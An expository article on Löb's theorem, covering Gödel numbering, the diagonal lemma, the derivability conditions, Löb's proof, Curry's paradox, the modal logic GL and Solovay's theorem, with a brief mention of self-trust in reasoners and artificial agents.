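# Löb's theorem and self-trust in formal reasoners

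## What it means for a formal system to trust itself

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Hugo Löb published in 1955, limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. It states that a system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can prove "if S has a proof in this system, then S is true" only for sentences S that it already proves. People who do arithmetic accept this conditional for every sentence because they think the axioms are true and the rules reliable. Their trust in the system therefore goes beyond what can be proved inside it. Philosophers and computer scientists have applied the result to reasoners, human or artificial, who want to rely on their own conclusions, and they disagree about what such a reasoner should do.

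### Proof, consistency and soundness

A formal system consists of an exactly specified language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step obeys the rules. Peano arithmetic, or PA, has axioms for zero, for the successor of a number (the next number, written with a stroke, so that 0′ is one and 0″ is two), and for addition and multiplication. It also has an induction scheme, by which every number has a property if zero has it and the successor of any number with the property has it too. The scheme supplies infinitely many axioms, one for each property that the language can express, but a mechanical procedure can still check whether a given sentence is one of them.

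A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. For example, one addition axiom gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, and another gives 0′ + 0 = 0′. Substituting equals for equals yields 0′ + 0′ = 0″, which completes a proof that one plus one is two. Logicians write ⊢ φ when the system under discussion has a proof of the sentence φ.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every sentence. One can therefore define a consistent system more simply as one that does not prove a chosen absurdity, written ⊥. In arithmetic, ⊥ is usually 0 = 0′ (zero equals one). Soundness is a stronger property, which a system has if it proves only true sentences. Every sound system is consistent, because a sentence and its negation are never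 both true, but a consistent system can still prove false sentences.

### How arithmetic can contain sentences about proofs

PA's sentences are about numbers, but "PA is consistent" and "PA is sound" don't look like claims about numbers. In 1931, Kurt Gödel gave every sentence a code number, which turned claims about sentences into claims about numbers.

In the scheme set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, the symbol 0 gets the number 1, the successor stroke gets 2 and the equals sign gets 5. The sentence 0 = 0 thus becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. To pack the sequence into one number, raise the first prime to the first entry, the second prime to the second entry, and so on, then multiply:

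2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430.

Every number splits into primes in just one way, so one can always recover the expression from its number. The number 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2 and so the expression 0′. Writing the symbols' codes in a row would be ambiguous. Scientific American's *How Gödel numbers let you do math with math itself* gives the example of a scheme in which 0 + 0 = 0 becomes 611656, which can also be decoded as the gibberish "0 not not 0 = 0".

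Proofs are sequences of formulas, so they get numbers in the same way. One can calculate whether x is the number of a correct proof of the formula numbered y, and an arithmetical formula, Prf(x, y), holds exactly when it is. The formula "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)" then expresses that the formula numbered y is provable. The notation □φ abbreviates the sentence that applies this provability formula to the number of φ.

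The symbols ⊢ and □ are easy to confuse, and almost everything later depends on distinguishing them. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) explains that ⊢ φ is our assertion, made from outside PA, that a proof of φ exists, whereas □φ is a sentence that can be used within PA's proofs. For example, "⊢ 0 = 0" is a true English statement about PA, while "□(0 = 0)" is a long formula of arithmetic stating that some number codes a proof of formula 2430, which is 0 = 0.

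□φ is true exactly when ⊢ φ holds. If a proof of φ exists, then PA also proves □φ, since one can compute the code of the proof and verify it line by line. If no proof exists, PA may be unable to prove that none does. For example, the formula 0 = 0′ has the code 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ × 7², or 119,070, under the same scheme. If PA is consistent, no number codes a proof of this formula, and PA proves this for each particular number. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA then cannot prove the general statement that no number codes such a proof. This statement is ¬□⊥, the arithmetical rendering of "PA is consistent".

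### A sentence about itself

The proof of that theorem, like the proof of Löb's, needs a sentence that refers to itself. The language of arithmetic has no word for "this sentence", but the diagonal lemma supplies a substitute. It says that for any property A that the language can express, there is a sentence D such that

⊢ D ↔ A(the code of D).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* builds D by feeding a formula its own code number, and the trick survives translation into words. Take as the property "has no proof". Some formulas have a gap where a number can go, as "… is even" does. Now consider this one:

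*The sentence you get by writing the number … into the gap of formula number … has no proof.*

(Both sets of dots stand for the same number.) This formula has a code, say k. Write k into its own gap:

*The sentence you get by writing the number k into the gap of formula number k has no proof.*

We call this sentence G. It is about the sentence produced by writing k into formula number k. Formula number k is the gapped formula above, so that sentence is G itself. G therefore holds if and only if G has no proof. PA proves this equivalence, ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G, because substitution is a mechanical operation that arithmetic can describe. A fixed point is a sentence that is provably equivalent to a statement about itself in this way.

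The lemma guarantees only that G and ¬□G have the same truth value, which is less than sameness of meaning, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises some caution in reading G as "I am not provable". The arguments use only the equivalence. If PA proved G, it would also prove □G, by the line-by-line check described above, and ¬□G, by the equivalence. So a consistent PA does not prove G. Formalising this argument within PA gives ⊢ ¬□⊥ → G, so a consistent PA does not prove ¬□⊥ either.

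### Degrees of self-trust

In the weakest sense, a system trusts itself if it proves its own consistency, ¬□⊥. A more useful kind of trust concerns a particular sentence φ and takes the form □φ → φ, which means that if the system proves φ, then φ is true. Logicians call this reflection for φ. The strongest kind, general self-trust, is reflection for every sentence, which amounts to the system accepting its own soundness.

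General self-trust has to be expressed as an infinite list of conditionals, one for each φ. The single sentence "everything I prove is true" can't be written in arithmetic, because Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines truth for arithmetic. Nogina (2014) points out in *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic* that every conditional on PA's list is true of the numbers, though PA does not prove all of them.

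Consistency is a special case of reflection. When φ is the absurdity ⊥, reflection becomes □⊥ → ⊥, or "if PA proves that zero equals one, then zero equals one". A conditional with a false consequent is true just when its antecedent is false, so this is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. Accepting reflection for all sentences therefore means accepting consistency. Since a consistent PA does not prove its own consistency, it cannot prove every instance of reflection.

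Some instances of reflection require stronger assumptions than others, depending on the sentence. PA proves reflection for 0 = 0 because it proves 0 = 0, and a conditional follows from its consequent. For universal claims that can be tested number by number, such as "no number codes a proof of formula 119,070", the consistency of PA is enough. If such a claim were false, there would be a counterexample that PA could prove by calculation, so a proof of the claim would make PA inconsistent. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) notes that even a very weak arithmetic can prove that consistency is equivalent to reflection for suitably simple universal claims.

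For existential claims consistency is not enough. Suppose someone adds to PA the axiom □⊥, "PA proves that zero equals one". If PA is consistent then so is the enlarged system, because PA does not prove the opposite. But the enlarged system now has a theorem stating that a certain number exists, the code of a PA proof of 0 = 0′, and there is no such number. It will never contradict itself and it is wrong about its own foundations. General self-trust rules out errors of this sort as well, which is why it is worth so much more than a certificate of consistency. (There is a still stronger version, uniform reflection, which covers formulas with a variable in them and says of all numbers together that whatever PA proves of a number holds of it.)

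### From systems that prove to reasoners who believe

Trust, in the ordinary sense, is something that people have. The logician Raymond Smullyan was largely responsible for connecting it to formal systems. He saw what he called a "complete parallelism" between logicians who believe and systems that prove. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) takes this remark as its starting point. Smullyan's puzzle book *Forever Undecided* (1987) develops the idea at length. Its reasoners believe every logical truth, and if they believe p and "if p then q", they sooner or later believe q. The logician's statement that p is provable can then be replaced with the statement that the reasoner believes p, or will believe it.

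| In symbols | For a system | For a reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| ⊢ φ | φ has a proof | the reasoner believes φ |
| □φ | the sentence "φ has a proof" | the thought "I believe φ, or will" |
| ¬□⊥ | "I am consistent" | "I never believe an absurdity" |
| □φ → φ | "if I prove φ, it is true" | "if I believe φ, I am right about it" |
| □φ → φ for every φ | "I am sound" | "I am never wrong" |

Smullyan uses "conceited" for a reasoner who accepts the last line. The enlarged system above corresponds to a reasoner who believes he is inconsistent. He may in fact be consistent, but he must have at least one false belief.

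One can object that the parallel idealizes real believers. Nobody believes all the logical consequences of what he believes, and Smullyan admits that his reasoners would need something like immortality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* raises a different objection. It considers the comparison between formal provability and knowledge misguided, since most logics of knowledge include the principle that whatever one knows is true, and the logic of provability cannot include it. That seems right about knowledge, which is true by definition, but the objection is weaker against a comparison with belief. *Languages with Self-Reference II* (Perlis 1988) observes that calling a sentence someone's belief leaves open that it is false, even though the believer regards it as true. A reasoner who reflects on his beliefs as beliefs is therefore in much the same position as PA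 with respect to □φ, because he still needs a reason to get from the fact that he holds a view to the view itself.

### Relying on conclusions not yet seen

Someone who has just read a proof of φ can believe φ because of the proof, without also appealing to the principle that whatever is provable is true. Reflection, the principle □φ → φ, is useful when the reasoner doesn't have the proof in front of him. Mathematicians, for example, cite results whose proofs they remember checking years ago but could not now reconstruct. Similarly, a program could list PA's proofs one after another and ring a bell if it reached a proof of φ. Anyone who decides in advance to act on the bell is relying on □φ → φ, and must accept it before seeing any proof. Every reasoner who plans is in this position, because a plan to work out the answer tomorrow and act on it is only as good as tomorrow's reasoning. Ahrenbach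 connects the problem with research on artificial agents' confidence in their own conclusions, where it is called the Löbian obstacle.

The difficulty is that forming a belief about one's own beliefs can make that new belief false. Perlis gives a simple case. Suppose an agent has exactly two beliefs. If it comes to believe that it has only two, it then has three, and the new belief is false. The belief "I have at least two beliefs" would have been true.

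Self-trust can go wrong in a similar way. Smullyan illustrates this with an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A native tells a visiting reasoner, "You will never believe that I am a knight." The visitor is conceited, in that he believes all his beliefs are true. He reasons that if the native is a knave, the statement is false, so he will come to believe that the native is a knight. Since his beliefs are always true, the native would then be a knight, which contradicts the supposition. He concludes that the native is a knight. But this belief makes the native's statement false, so the native is a knave. The visitor also concludes that the native spoke truly, and so believes that he does not believe the native is a knight. If he can notice his own beliefs, he now has a contradiction. A more modest visitor would not have assumed that his beliefs are always true,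 and would have avoided both the false belief and the contradiction.

The visitor did not need to be conceited about all his beliefs, since his argument used reflection for only one proposition. He could also have escaped by doubting what he had heard about the island. PA cannot escape this way because the native's remark has the form G ↔ ¬□G, and PA proves such an equivalence by the diagonal lemma.

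Self-trust can fail by leading to a contradiction. It can also fail by leading to an unsupported belief, which is harder to notice. Suppose a reasoner with no evidence about the number of stars in the galaxy adopts the principle "if I believe that the number is even, then it is even". Given modest assumptions about how he reasons about his own beliefs, Löb's theorem implies that he will come to believe that the number is even. He might be right, and he might never contradict himself, but nothing supports the belief except his confidence in himself. From here on, self-trust is *safe* when it leads neither to a contradiction nor to an unsupported belief of this kind.

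## Löb's theorem and its proof

Löb found his theorem while answering a question that the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability, and PA does not prove G if PA is consistent. Henkin asked about the opposite case, whether PA proves a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that ⊢ H ↔ □H.

The meaning of H doesn't settle whether PA proves it. If PA proves H, then □H is true and so is H. If PA does not prove H, then □H is false and so is H. Both cases are coherent, just as "this sentence is true" could be true or false without contradiction. Only the possibility that PA refutes H could be ruled out from the start. If PA refuted H, it would also prove ¬□H, which says that H has no proof. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so PA would in effect have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules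 out. Halbach and Visser (2014), in *The Henkin Sentence*, think Henkin probably saw this, because he asked only whether the sentence was provable or independent (neither provable nor refutable).

### Kreisel's reply and Löb's answer

Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula one uses to express provability. By his standard, a formula P(x) expresses provability in PA if PA proves P(n) for exactly those numbers n that are codes of theorems. This is a weak standard, and Kreisel could meet it with formulas designed to give either answer.

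Henkin suggested simpler examples to the same effect, which Halbach and Visser set out. Diagonalization gives an arithmetical name t for the code of the sentence "t ≠ t, and formula t has a proof". Define P(x) as "x ≠ t, and formula x has a proof". P agrees with ordinary provability for every formula except number t. Formula t contains the false clause t ≠ t, so PA refutes it and, if consistent, does not prove it. P(t) is that same sentence, so PA doesn't prove P(t) either, and P meets Kreisel's standard. P(t) therefore ascribes "provability" to its own code number, and PA refutes it. Starting instead from "t = t, or formula t has a proof" gives a sentence of this kind that PA proves.

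Henkin rejected these examples in a 1954 review. He wrote that a formula of the last kind expresses "provable or equal to a certain number", which is a different proposition from "provable" even if the same numbers satisfy both. He was asking about the standard formula, "there is a number that codes a proof of x", and Kreisel's methods did not apply to it. Henkin's complaint seems fair, since the trick depends on making an exception for a single sentence. But Kreisel did show that two formulas can be true of exactly the same numbers while PA proves different things about them, a fact that matters later.

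Löb settled the standard case in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955) by showing that PA proves H. An earlier version of the paper covered only Henkin's sentence, and Löb credits the referee in a footnote with suggesting the general theorem. The argument generalizes because it uses only one half of the equivalence, □H → H, so it works for any sentence A for which PA proves □A → A. When Visser asked Kreisel who the referee was, Kreisel said it must have been Henkin, and Henkin later confirmed this.

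### Three conditions on provability

Löb did not try to say which formulas truly express provability. He listed some properties that any reasonable provability formula has, and showed that these are enough for the proof. As Halbach and Visser point out, this gave him an easier task than Kreisel's, because it does no harm if a few irrelevant formulas have the properties too. His paper lists five conditions, which simplify an earlier set from a 1939 textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. Later logicians found that three suffice, and they call them the derivability conditions:

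- **Necessitation:** if ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ.
- **Distribution:** ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **Introspection:** ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

PA satisfies necessitation because it can check a given proof line by line. It satisfies distribution because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ as the last line gives a proof of ψ, and PA can prove that this always works.

Introspection takes more work to prove. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains that one must carry out the argument for necessitation inside PA, which takes about a dozen tedious pages. The idea is simpler. □φ means that some number passes a mechanical test for coding a proof of φ. If a number passes, a calculation in PA confirms it, and PA can prove this general fact about its own calculations.

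Necessitation applies only to theorems, and says that if PA proves φ, then PA also proves □φ. The rule is easy to confuse with the conditional φ → □φ, "if φ is true, PA can prove it", which is often false. For example, if PA is consistent, G is true but has no proof, so G → □G is false.

The reasoner who convinced himself that the number of stars is even has three corresponding habits, none of which seem reckless. He notices what he believes (necessitation), he knows that he draws the consequences of his beliefs (distribution), and he knows that he notices what he believes (introspection).

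Kreisel's formula with "x ≠ t" lacks distribution, so Löb's result does not cover it.

### The proof from a fixed point

Löb's theorem states that, for every sentence φ,

if ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

Löb's rule is the step from the first of these to the second. We prove that it is valid by applying the diagonal lemma to the property "if formula x has a proof, then φ". The lemma gives a sentence ψ provably equivalent to □ψ → φ. Roughly, ψ is the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then φ". The derivation then takes twelve lines.

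| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | necessitation, from 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | distribution, from 3 |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | distribution, from 4 |
| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | introspection |
| 7 | □ψ → □φ | logic, from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | the hypothesis of the theorem |
| 9 | □ψ → φ | logic, from 7 and 8 |
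| 10 | ψ | the other half of line 1, with 9 |
| 11 | □ψ | necessitation, from 10 |
| 12 | φ | logic, from 9 and 11 |

The first seven lines do not use the hypothesis, so they hold for any φ. They show that a proof of ψ would yield a proof of φ. Since ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ, a proof of ψ can be turned into a proof of □ψ → φ. By introspection, the proof of ψ also yields a proof of □ψ, and combining these two results gives a proof of φ.

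Line 8 introduces the hypothesis, which is used only to get from "φ is provable" to φ. This gives □ψ → φ at line 9. That formula is equivalent to ψ, so PA has proved ψ. PA can therefore prove □ψ, and φ follows from line 9.

Someone who has a PA proof of □φ → φ can follow the twelve lines of the derivation to write out a PA proof of φ.

Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. Since ⊢ H ↔ □H, PA proves □H → H, so by Löb's rule it proves H. The same argument applies to every sentence that is provably equivalent to its own provability, however it is constructed, as long as the provability formula meets the three conditions.

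The general theorem matters more for self-trust than H does. Gödel remarked as early as 1933 that some instances of reflection must be unprovable, but this remark did not settle how many. By Löb's theorem, PA proves reflection for a sentence only in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the trivial case, where PA already proves the sentence itself. Reflection is therefore unprovable for any ordinary claim that PA does not prove, as well as for absurdities and other special cases.

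Löb's theorem can also help in finding proofs. A mathematician trying to prove φ in PA may assume that φ is provable in PA. If PA can derive φ from that assumption, then PA proves φ without it. Löb's rule permits this step, even though it looks like cheating.

### An absurd example

George Boolos, a logician who wrote much of the standard work on provability, uses "two plus two is five" as his example of an absurdity in *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Explained in Words of One Syllable* (1994). Take this as φ, and suppose that PA proves the following conditional:

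*If PA proves that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5.*

The conditional seems harmless because it does not claim that 2 + 2 = 5, and a person who trusts PA will readily accept it. Let ψ be the sentence "if PA proves this sentence, then 2 + 2 = 5". The following argument uses only steps that PA can carry out.

Let ψ be the sentence "if PA proves ψ, then 2 + 2 = 5." Suppose that PA proves ψ. Then PA also proves that it proves ψ, and from ψ and the fact that ψ is provable, PA can derive 2 + 2 = 5. By the conditional "if PA proves that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5," it follows that 2 + 2 = 5. So if PA proves ψ, then 2 + 2 = 5, which is ψ itself. Since this argument uses only steps available in PA, PA proves ψ, and therefore 2 + 2 = 5.

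PA also proves that 2 + 2 is not 5, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove the conditional we started with.

### Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem

Löb's theorem gives a version of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem when φ is ⊥. Reflection is then the statement of consistency, ¬□⊥. By Löb's rule, if ⊢ ¬□⊥, then ⊢ ⊥, so a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) derives Gödel's theorem this way, with 0 = 1 as the absurdity.

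The proofs also match. Replacing φ with ⊥ turns the fixed point ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) into ψ ↔ (□ψ → ⊥), which is the same as ψ ↔ ¬□ψ. So ψ is Gödel's sentence G, and the twelve lines prove his theorem. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) treats Löb's theorem as a straightforward extension of Gödel's and notes that one can prove either first.

One can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's without constructing a new self-referential sentence. *Gödel II and Löb's theorem*, an article on the forum LessWrong, outlines the argument. Let T be PA or a stronger system of the same kind, and let □ stand for provability in T.

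1. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ.
2. Then T also proves the contrapositive, ¬φ → ¬□φ.
3. Add ¬φ to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system, T + ¬φ, proves ¬□φ.
4. ¬□φ is equivalent to the consistency of T + ¬φ, so T + ¬φ proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second theorem, T + ¬φ is inconsistent.
6. An absurdity therefore follows from T together with ¬φ, which means that T proves φ.

Step 4 needs some care because □φ is about proofs in T, whereas Gödel's theorem is about what T + ¬φ proves about itself. Proof by contradiction connects the two. T derives a contradiction from ¬φ exactly when it proves φ, so T + ¬φ is consistent exactly when T does not prove φ. This is an elementary fact about proofs, and T can prove it.

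This argument is shorter than the twelve-line proof because it assumes Gödel's second theorem. Deriving Gödel's theorem from Löb's would therefore be circular if one relied on this argument alone. The fixed-point proof avoids the circularity because it assumes only the diagonal lemma and the three conditions.

The argument from Gödel's theorem makes it easier to see what is wrong with self-trust about an open question. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" but does not prove φ. Then T + ¬φ is consistent. Since T + ¬φ proves both ¬φ and "if T proves φ, then φ", it proves that T does not prove φ. It therefore also proves that T + ¬φ is consistent, but a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

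### Curry's paradox

Löb ended his paper with a short argument about ordinary language, again at the referee's suggestion. Pick any sentence A, and give the name B to the following one:

*If this sentence is true, A is true as well.*

Let B be the sentence "If B is true, then A is true", and suppose that B is true. Then if B is true, so is A. Since we have supposed that B is true, A is true. This shows that if B is true, then A is true. But this is just B, so B is true, and hence A is true. The argument works for any sentence A. The philosopher Graham Priest, in an essay in *Inference* (2021), uses "Julius Caesar was a frog" as A.

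Philosophers now call this Curry's paradox, after Haskell Curry, who published a related argument about properties in 1942. Medieval logicians knew of similar puzzles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017) credits Löb and the philosopher Peter Geach, both writing in 1955, with first deriving the paradox from principles about meaning and truth alone. Löb does not mention Curry. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Curry's Paradox* quotes Johan van Benthem's 1978 remark on a "strange anti-parallel" between Gödel and Löb. Gödel turned a known paradox, the liar ("this sentence is not true"), into a theorem by replacing truth with provability, whereas Löb started from a theorem about provability and arrived at a paradox about truth.

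Löb also noticed that the argument never uses the word "not". Geach pointed out that changing the logic of negation doesn't block Curry's paradox, though it might block the liar paradox by letting a sentence and its negation both hold without everything else following. Blocking Curry's paradox while keeping the ordinary principles about truth requires changing the rules for "if".

Arithmetic avoids the paradox because it cannot express the principles about truth that the paradox needs. The argument infers B from "B is true" and "B is true" from B. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic permits both inferences for every sentence. Provability is the nearest substitute, but it permits less. If PA proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, which is enough for the last part of the argument. But PA does not in general prove □ψ → ψ.

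Without that move, the supposition that ψ is provable leads only to □φ, by introspection and distribution (line 7 of the proof), and not to φ. Curry's argument then works only if PA proves □φ → φ, which is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem. The paradox thus becomes a theorem about the sentences φ that satisfy this hypothesis. If PA had general self-trust, every sentence would satisfy it, and PA would prove every sentence, including 2 + 2 = 5.

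### Why reflection is true but not provable

If PA is sound, □φ → φ is true for every φ, and this seems to follow from what a proof is. Many people who meet the theorem are therefore puzzled that PA can't prove every instance of it.

An argument by cases shows that □φ → φ is true, but it doesn't give a proof in PA when φ is unprovable. If PA proves φ, then □φ → φ follows from φ. If PA doesn't prove φ, then □φ is false, and a conditional with a false antecedent is true. To turn this second case into a proof, PA would have to prove ¬□φ, which says that φ has no proof. As Boolos stresses, no consistent system of this kind can prove this for any sentence, because proving that even one sentence is unprovable proves consistency. Löb's theorem shows that no other argument in PA can prove □φ → φ in the second case either.

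The fact that any particular proof of φ can be checked in PA is not enough to prove reflection. For each number n, PA proves the conditional "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". If n does code a proof, φ is a theorem and the conditional follows. If n does not, PA proves that it doesn't, and the conditional follows because its antecedent is false. But reflection is a single statement about all numbers, and the proofs for each number do not necessarily combine into one proof of that statement.

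This gap between each and all matters because PA's axioms do not exclude numbers besides 0, 1, 2 and so on. The axioms also hold in "nonstandard" structures, which contain the ordinary numbers and additional elements larger than all of them. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* uses these structures to explain how reflection can fail. One of the extra elements may pass the arithmetical test for coding a proof of φ, even though it codes no real proof, because the "proof" would have infinitely many steps. □φ is then true in that structure, but φ may be false there. Whatever PA proves must hold in every structure that satisfies its axioms, so PA cannot prove reflection for such a φ. We accept reflection because we have in mind the ordinary numbers, which code only finite proofs.

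Priest grants that Löb's proof is usually considered sound and Curry's fallacious, but the two arguments have the same structure, and he thinks both should fail. In his view, the instances of reflection are true by the meaning of "prove", which is roughly "establish", and a good system of arithmetic should be able to prove them. He points to systems that do. Their logic tolerates contradictions without letting everything follow from them, and in it one cannot always infer B from A and "if A then B", so Löb's derivation fails. These systems prove every truth of ordinary arithmetic, but they also prove both G and its negation.

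The appeal to meaning is unconvincing. □φ means that φ follows from a particular list of axioms, and statements can follow from axioms without being true, as some do in PA with □⊥ added as an axiom. Priest's other consideration, that we want axioms to capture all the truths of arithmetic, is more convincing, but few mathematicians would give up consistency and the most basic rule of inference for that. As of 2021, nobody knew whether these arithmetics prove Henkin's sentence.

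## Provability logic and the self-referential sentences it settles

Löb's twelve-line proof uses only the three derivability conditions, a fixed point and ordinary logic, so it works whatever φ is about. One can therefore set the arithmetic aside and study □ by itself, as modal logicians study "necessarily". The resulting system is Gödel–Löb logic, or GL. A mechanical procedure can decide whether GL proves a given formula, but no such procedure exists for PA. In GL, one can also rewrite sentences like G and H as equivalent sentences without self-reference.

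### The axioms of GL

The formulas of GL contain letters p, q and so on, which stand for arbitrary sentences, together with ⊥, the usual connectives and □. GL has three kinds of axiom:

- every tautology of propositional logic, such as p → p;
- distribution, □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ);
- Löb's axiom, □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

Its rules are modus ponens (from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ) and necessitation (from φ, infer □φ).

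Under Löb's rule, if the system proves reflection for φ, it proves φ. Löb's axiom is the same claim expressed in the system's own language, and Löb showed in his 1955 paper that PA proves it. For a reasoner, the axiom becomes "if I believe that I would be right to believe φ, then I believe φ." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the axiom first appeared as a modal principle in a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not consider arithmetic.

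The list omits introspection, □φ → □□φ, because it follows from the rest. Let ψ be "φ and □φ", and suppose that φ and □ψ both hold. Since ψ includes φ, □ψ gives □φ, so we have φ and □φ, which is ψ. GL therefore proves φ → (□ψ → ψ). Necessitation and distribution turn this into □φ → □(□ψ → ψ), and Löb's axiom then gives □φ → □ψ. Since ψ also includes □φ, □ψ implies □□φ, so GL proves □φ → □□φ.

### From Löb's rule to Löb's axiom

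One can also start from the three derivability conditions and add Löb's rule. Logicians call the system with distribution, necessitation and introspection K4. Let χ be Löb's axiom for some φ, that is, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. K4 proves reflection for χ:

| Line | K4 proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □χ → (□□(□φ → φ) → □□φ) | distribution |
| 2 | □(□φ → φ) → □□(□φ → φ) | introspection |
| 3 | □(□φ → φ) → (□□φ → □φ) | distribution |
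| 4 | □χ → (□(□φ → φ) → □φ) | logic, from 1, 2 and 3 |

Line 4 is □χ → χ, and Löb's rule turns it into χ.

Conversely, GL is closed under Löb's rule. If GL proves □φ → φ, then it proves □(□φ → φ) by necessitation, □φ by Löb's axiom, and φ by modus ponens. So K4 with the rule and K4 with the axiom have the same theorems. A reasoner who obeys the three conditions and always follows Löb's rule must therefore believe that he follows it.

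### A picture with worlds

Modal logicians interpret □ with diagrams of "possible worlds". A diagram consists of worlds, arrows between them, and a choice of which letters are true at each world. The formula □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world its arrows lead to. At a dead end, a world with no outgoing arrows, □φ is true for every φ, even ⊥, because there is no world where φ could fail. A dead end thus represents a situation in which the system is inconsistent and proves everything. If PA is consistent, □⊥ is true in some of its nonstandard models.

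Diagrams for GL must meet two conditions. First, the arrows are transitive, so if there is an arrow from u to v and one from v to w, there is also one from u to w. Second, there are no infinite ascending chains, in which each world has an arrow to the next. This means no world has an arrow to itself, since repeating that world forever would form such a chain.

Löb's axiom holds at every world of such a diagram. Suppose □φ is false at w. Then w sees a world where φ is false. If that world sees another where φ is false, we move to it, and we repeat this step as long as we can. The diagram has no infinite chains, so we must stop at some world v where φ is false but is true at every world v sees. Then □φ is true at v, so reflection for φ (□φ → φ) fails there. Since w sees v by transitivity, □(□φ → φ) is false at w. The premise of Löb's axiom is therefore false whenever its conclusion is false.

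In a model with three worlds, world 2 sees worlds 1 and 0, world 1 sees only world 0, and world 0 sees none. Let p be false only at world 1.

| World | p | □p | □p → p | □(□p → p) | Löb's axiom for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | false | true | true |
| 2 | true | false | true | false | true |

Reflection for p fails at world 1, so it is not a law of GL. Löb's axiom holds at all three worlds, but it can fail if endless chains are allowed. For example, if a single world sees itself and p is false there, then □p is false. This makes □p → p true, and so □(□p → p) is true as well. The premise of Löb's axiom is then true and its conclusion false. Logics of knowledge get the principle that whatever one knows is true by letting every world see itself, which makes reflection hold everywhere, but GL has to forbid any world from seeing itself.

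Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL's theorems are exactly the formulas true at every world of every such diagram, and that checking finite trees is enough. Dick de Jongh and Saul Kripke found the result independently. The decision procedure follows from it, because testing a formula only requires searching trees up to a certain depth for a counterexample. Bilotta's *Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* (2025) describes a program of this kind for HOL Light, a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof. The program takes a formula and returns either a certified theorem of GL or a diagram in which the formula fails.

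Mojtahedi and Sierra Miranda (2025), in *Provability Models*, attach a small theory to each world and count □φ as true at a world if φ is provable in the theory at every world it has an arrow to. These models no longer need to ban endless chains of arrows, provided that every attached theory obeys Löb's rule.

### Solovay's theorem

So far GL is a logic that PA obeys. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that, for formulas of this kind, it is the whole logic of provability in PA. To translate a modal formula into arithmetic, pick an arithmetical sentence for each letter and read □ as "PA proves". Solovay's theorem states that

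GL proves A if and only if PA proves every translation of A.

The left-to-right direction is easy because PA satisfies the derivability conditions and proves Löb's axiom. For the other direction, suppose GL does not prove A. Segerberg's result then gives a finite tree with A false at its root, and Solovay showed how to embed the tree in arithmetic.

The construction adds a new starting world below the root, one that sees the whole tree, and places a marker on it. It then goes through PA's proofs in order of their code numbers. When it reaches a proof that the marker will not finally rest at some world w, the marker moves to w if its current world sees w. The diagonal lemma allows this rule to refer to proofs about the marker's own path. Because the tree is finite, the marker eventually comes to rest. Each letter p translates as "the marker comes to rest at a world where p is true". PA can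 then verify that if the marker rests at a world of the tree, translated formulas are true exactly when the originals hold at that world.

The marker never moves. If it did, it would come to rest at a world where PA had proved it would not, so PA would have proved a falsehood. But if PA proved the translation of A, it would also prove that the marker does not come to rest at the root, where A is false, and the marker would then have to move to the root. So PA does not prove the translation of A.

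In *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search*, Becker and Sierra Miranda (2026) treat the search for a proof as a game between a verifier and a refuter. If A has no proof, the refuter has a winning strategy, which is a finite tree. Their construction copies this strategy into arithmetic in place of the worlds. The method also works for a logic that has two kinds of provability and no adequate class of diagrams.

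Solovay's theorem lets one establish facts about PA by drawing Kripke models. For example, □p ∨ □¬p, "the system proves p or refutes it", fails at a world that sees two worlds that see no others, one where p is true and one where p is false. By the theorem, there is an arithmetical sentence S for which PA does not prove □S ∨ □¬S. A proof of S or of ¬S would yield a proof of this disjunction, so PA proves neither, which is the conclusion of Gödel's first theorem.

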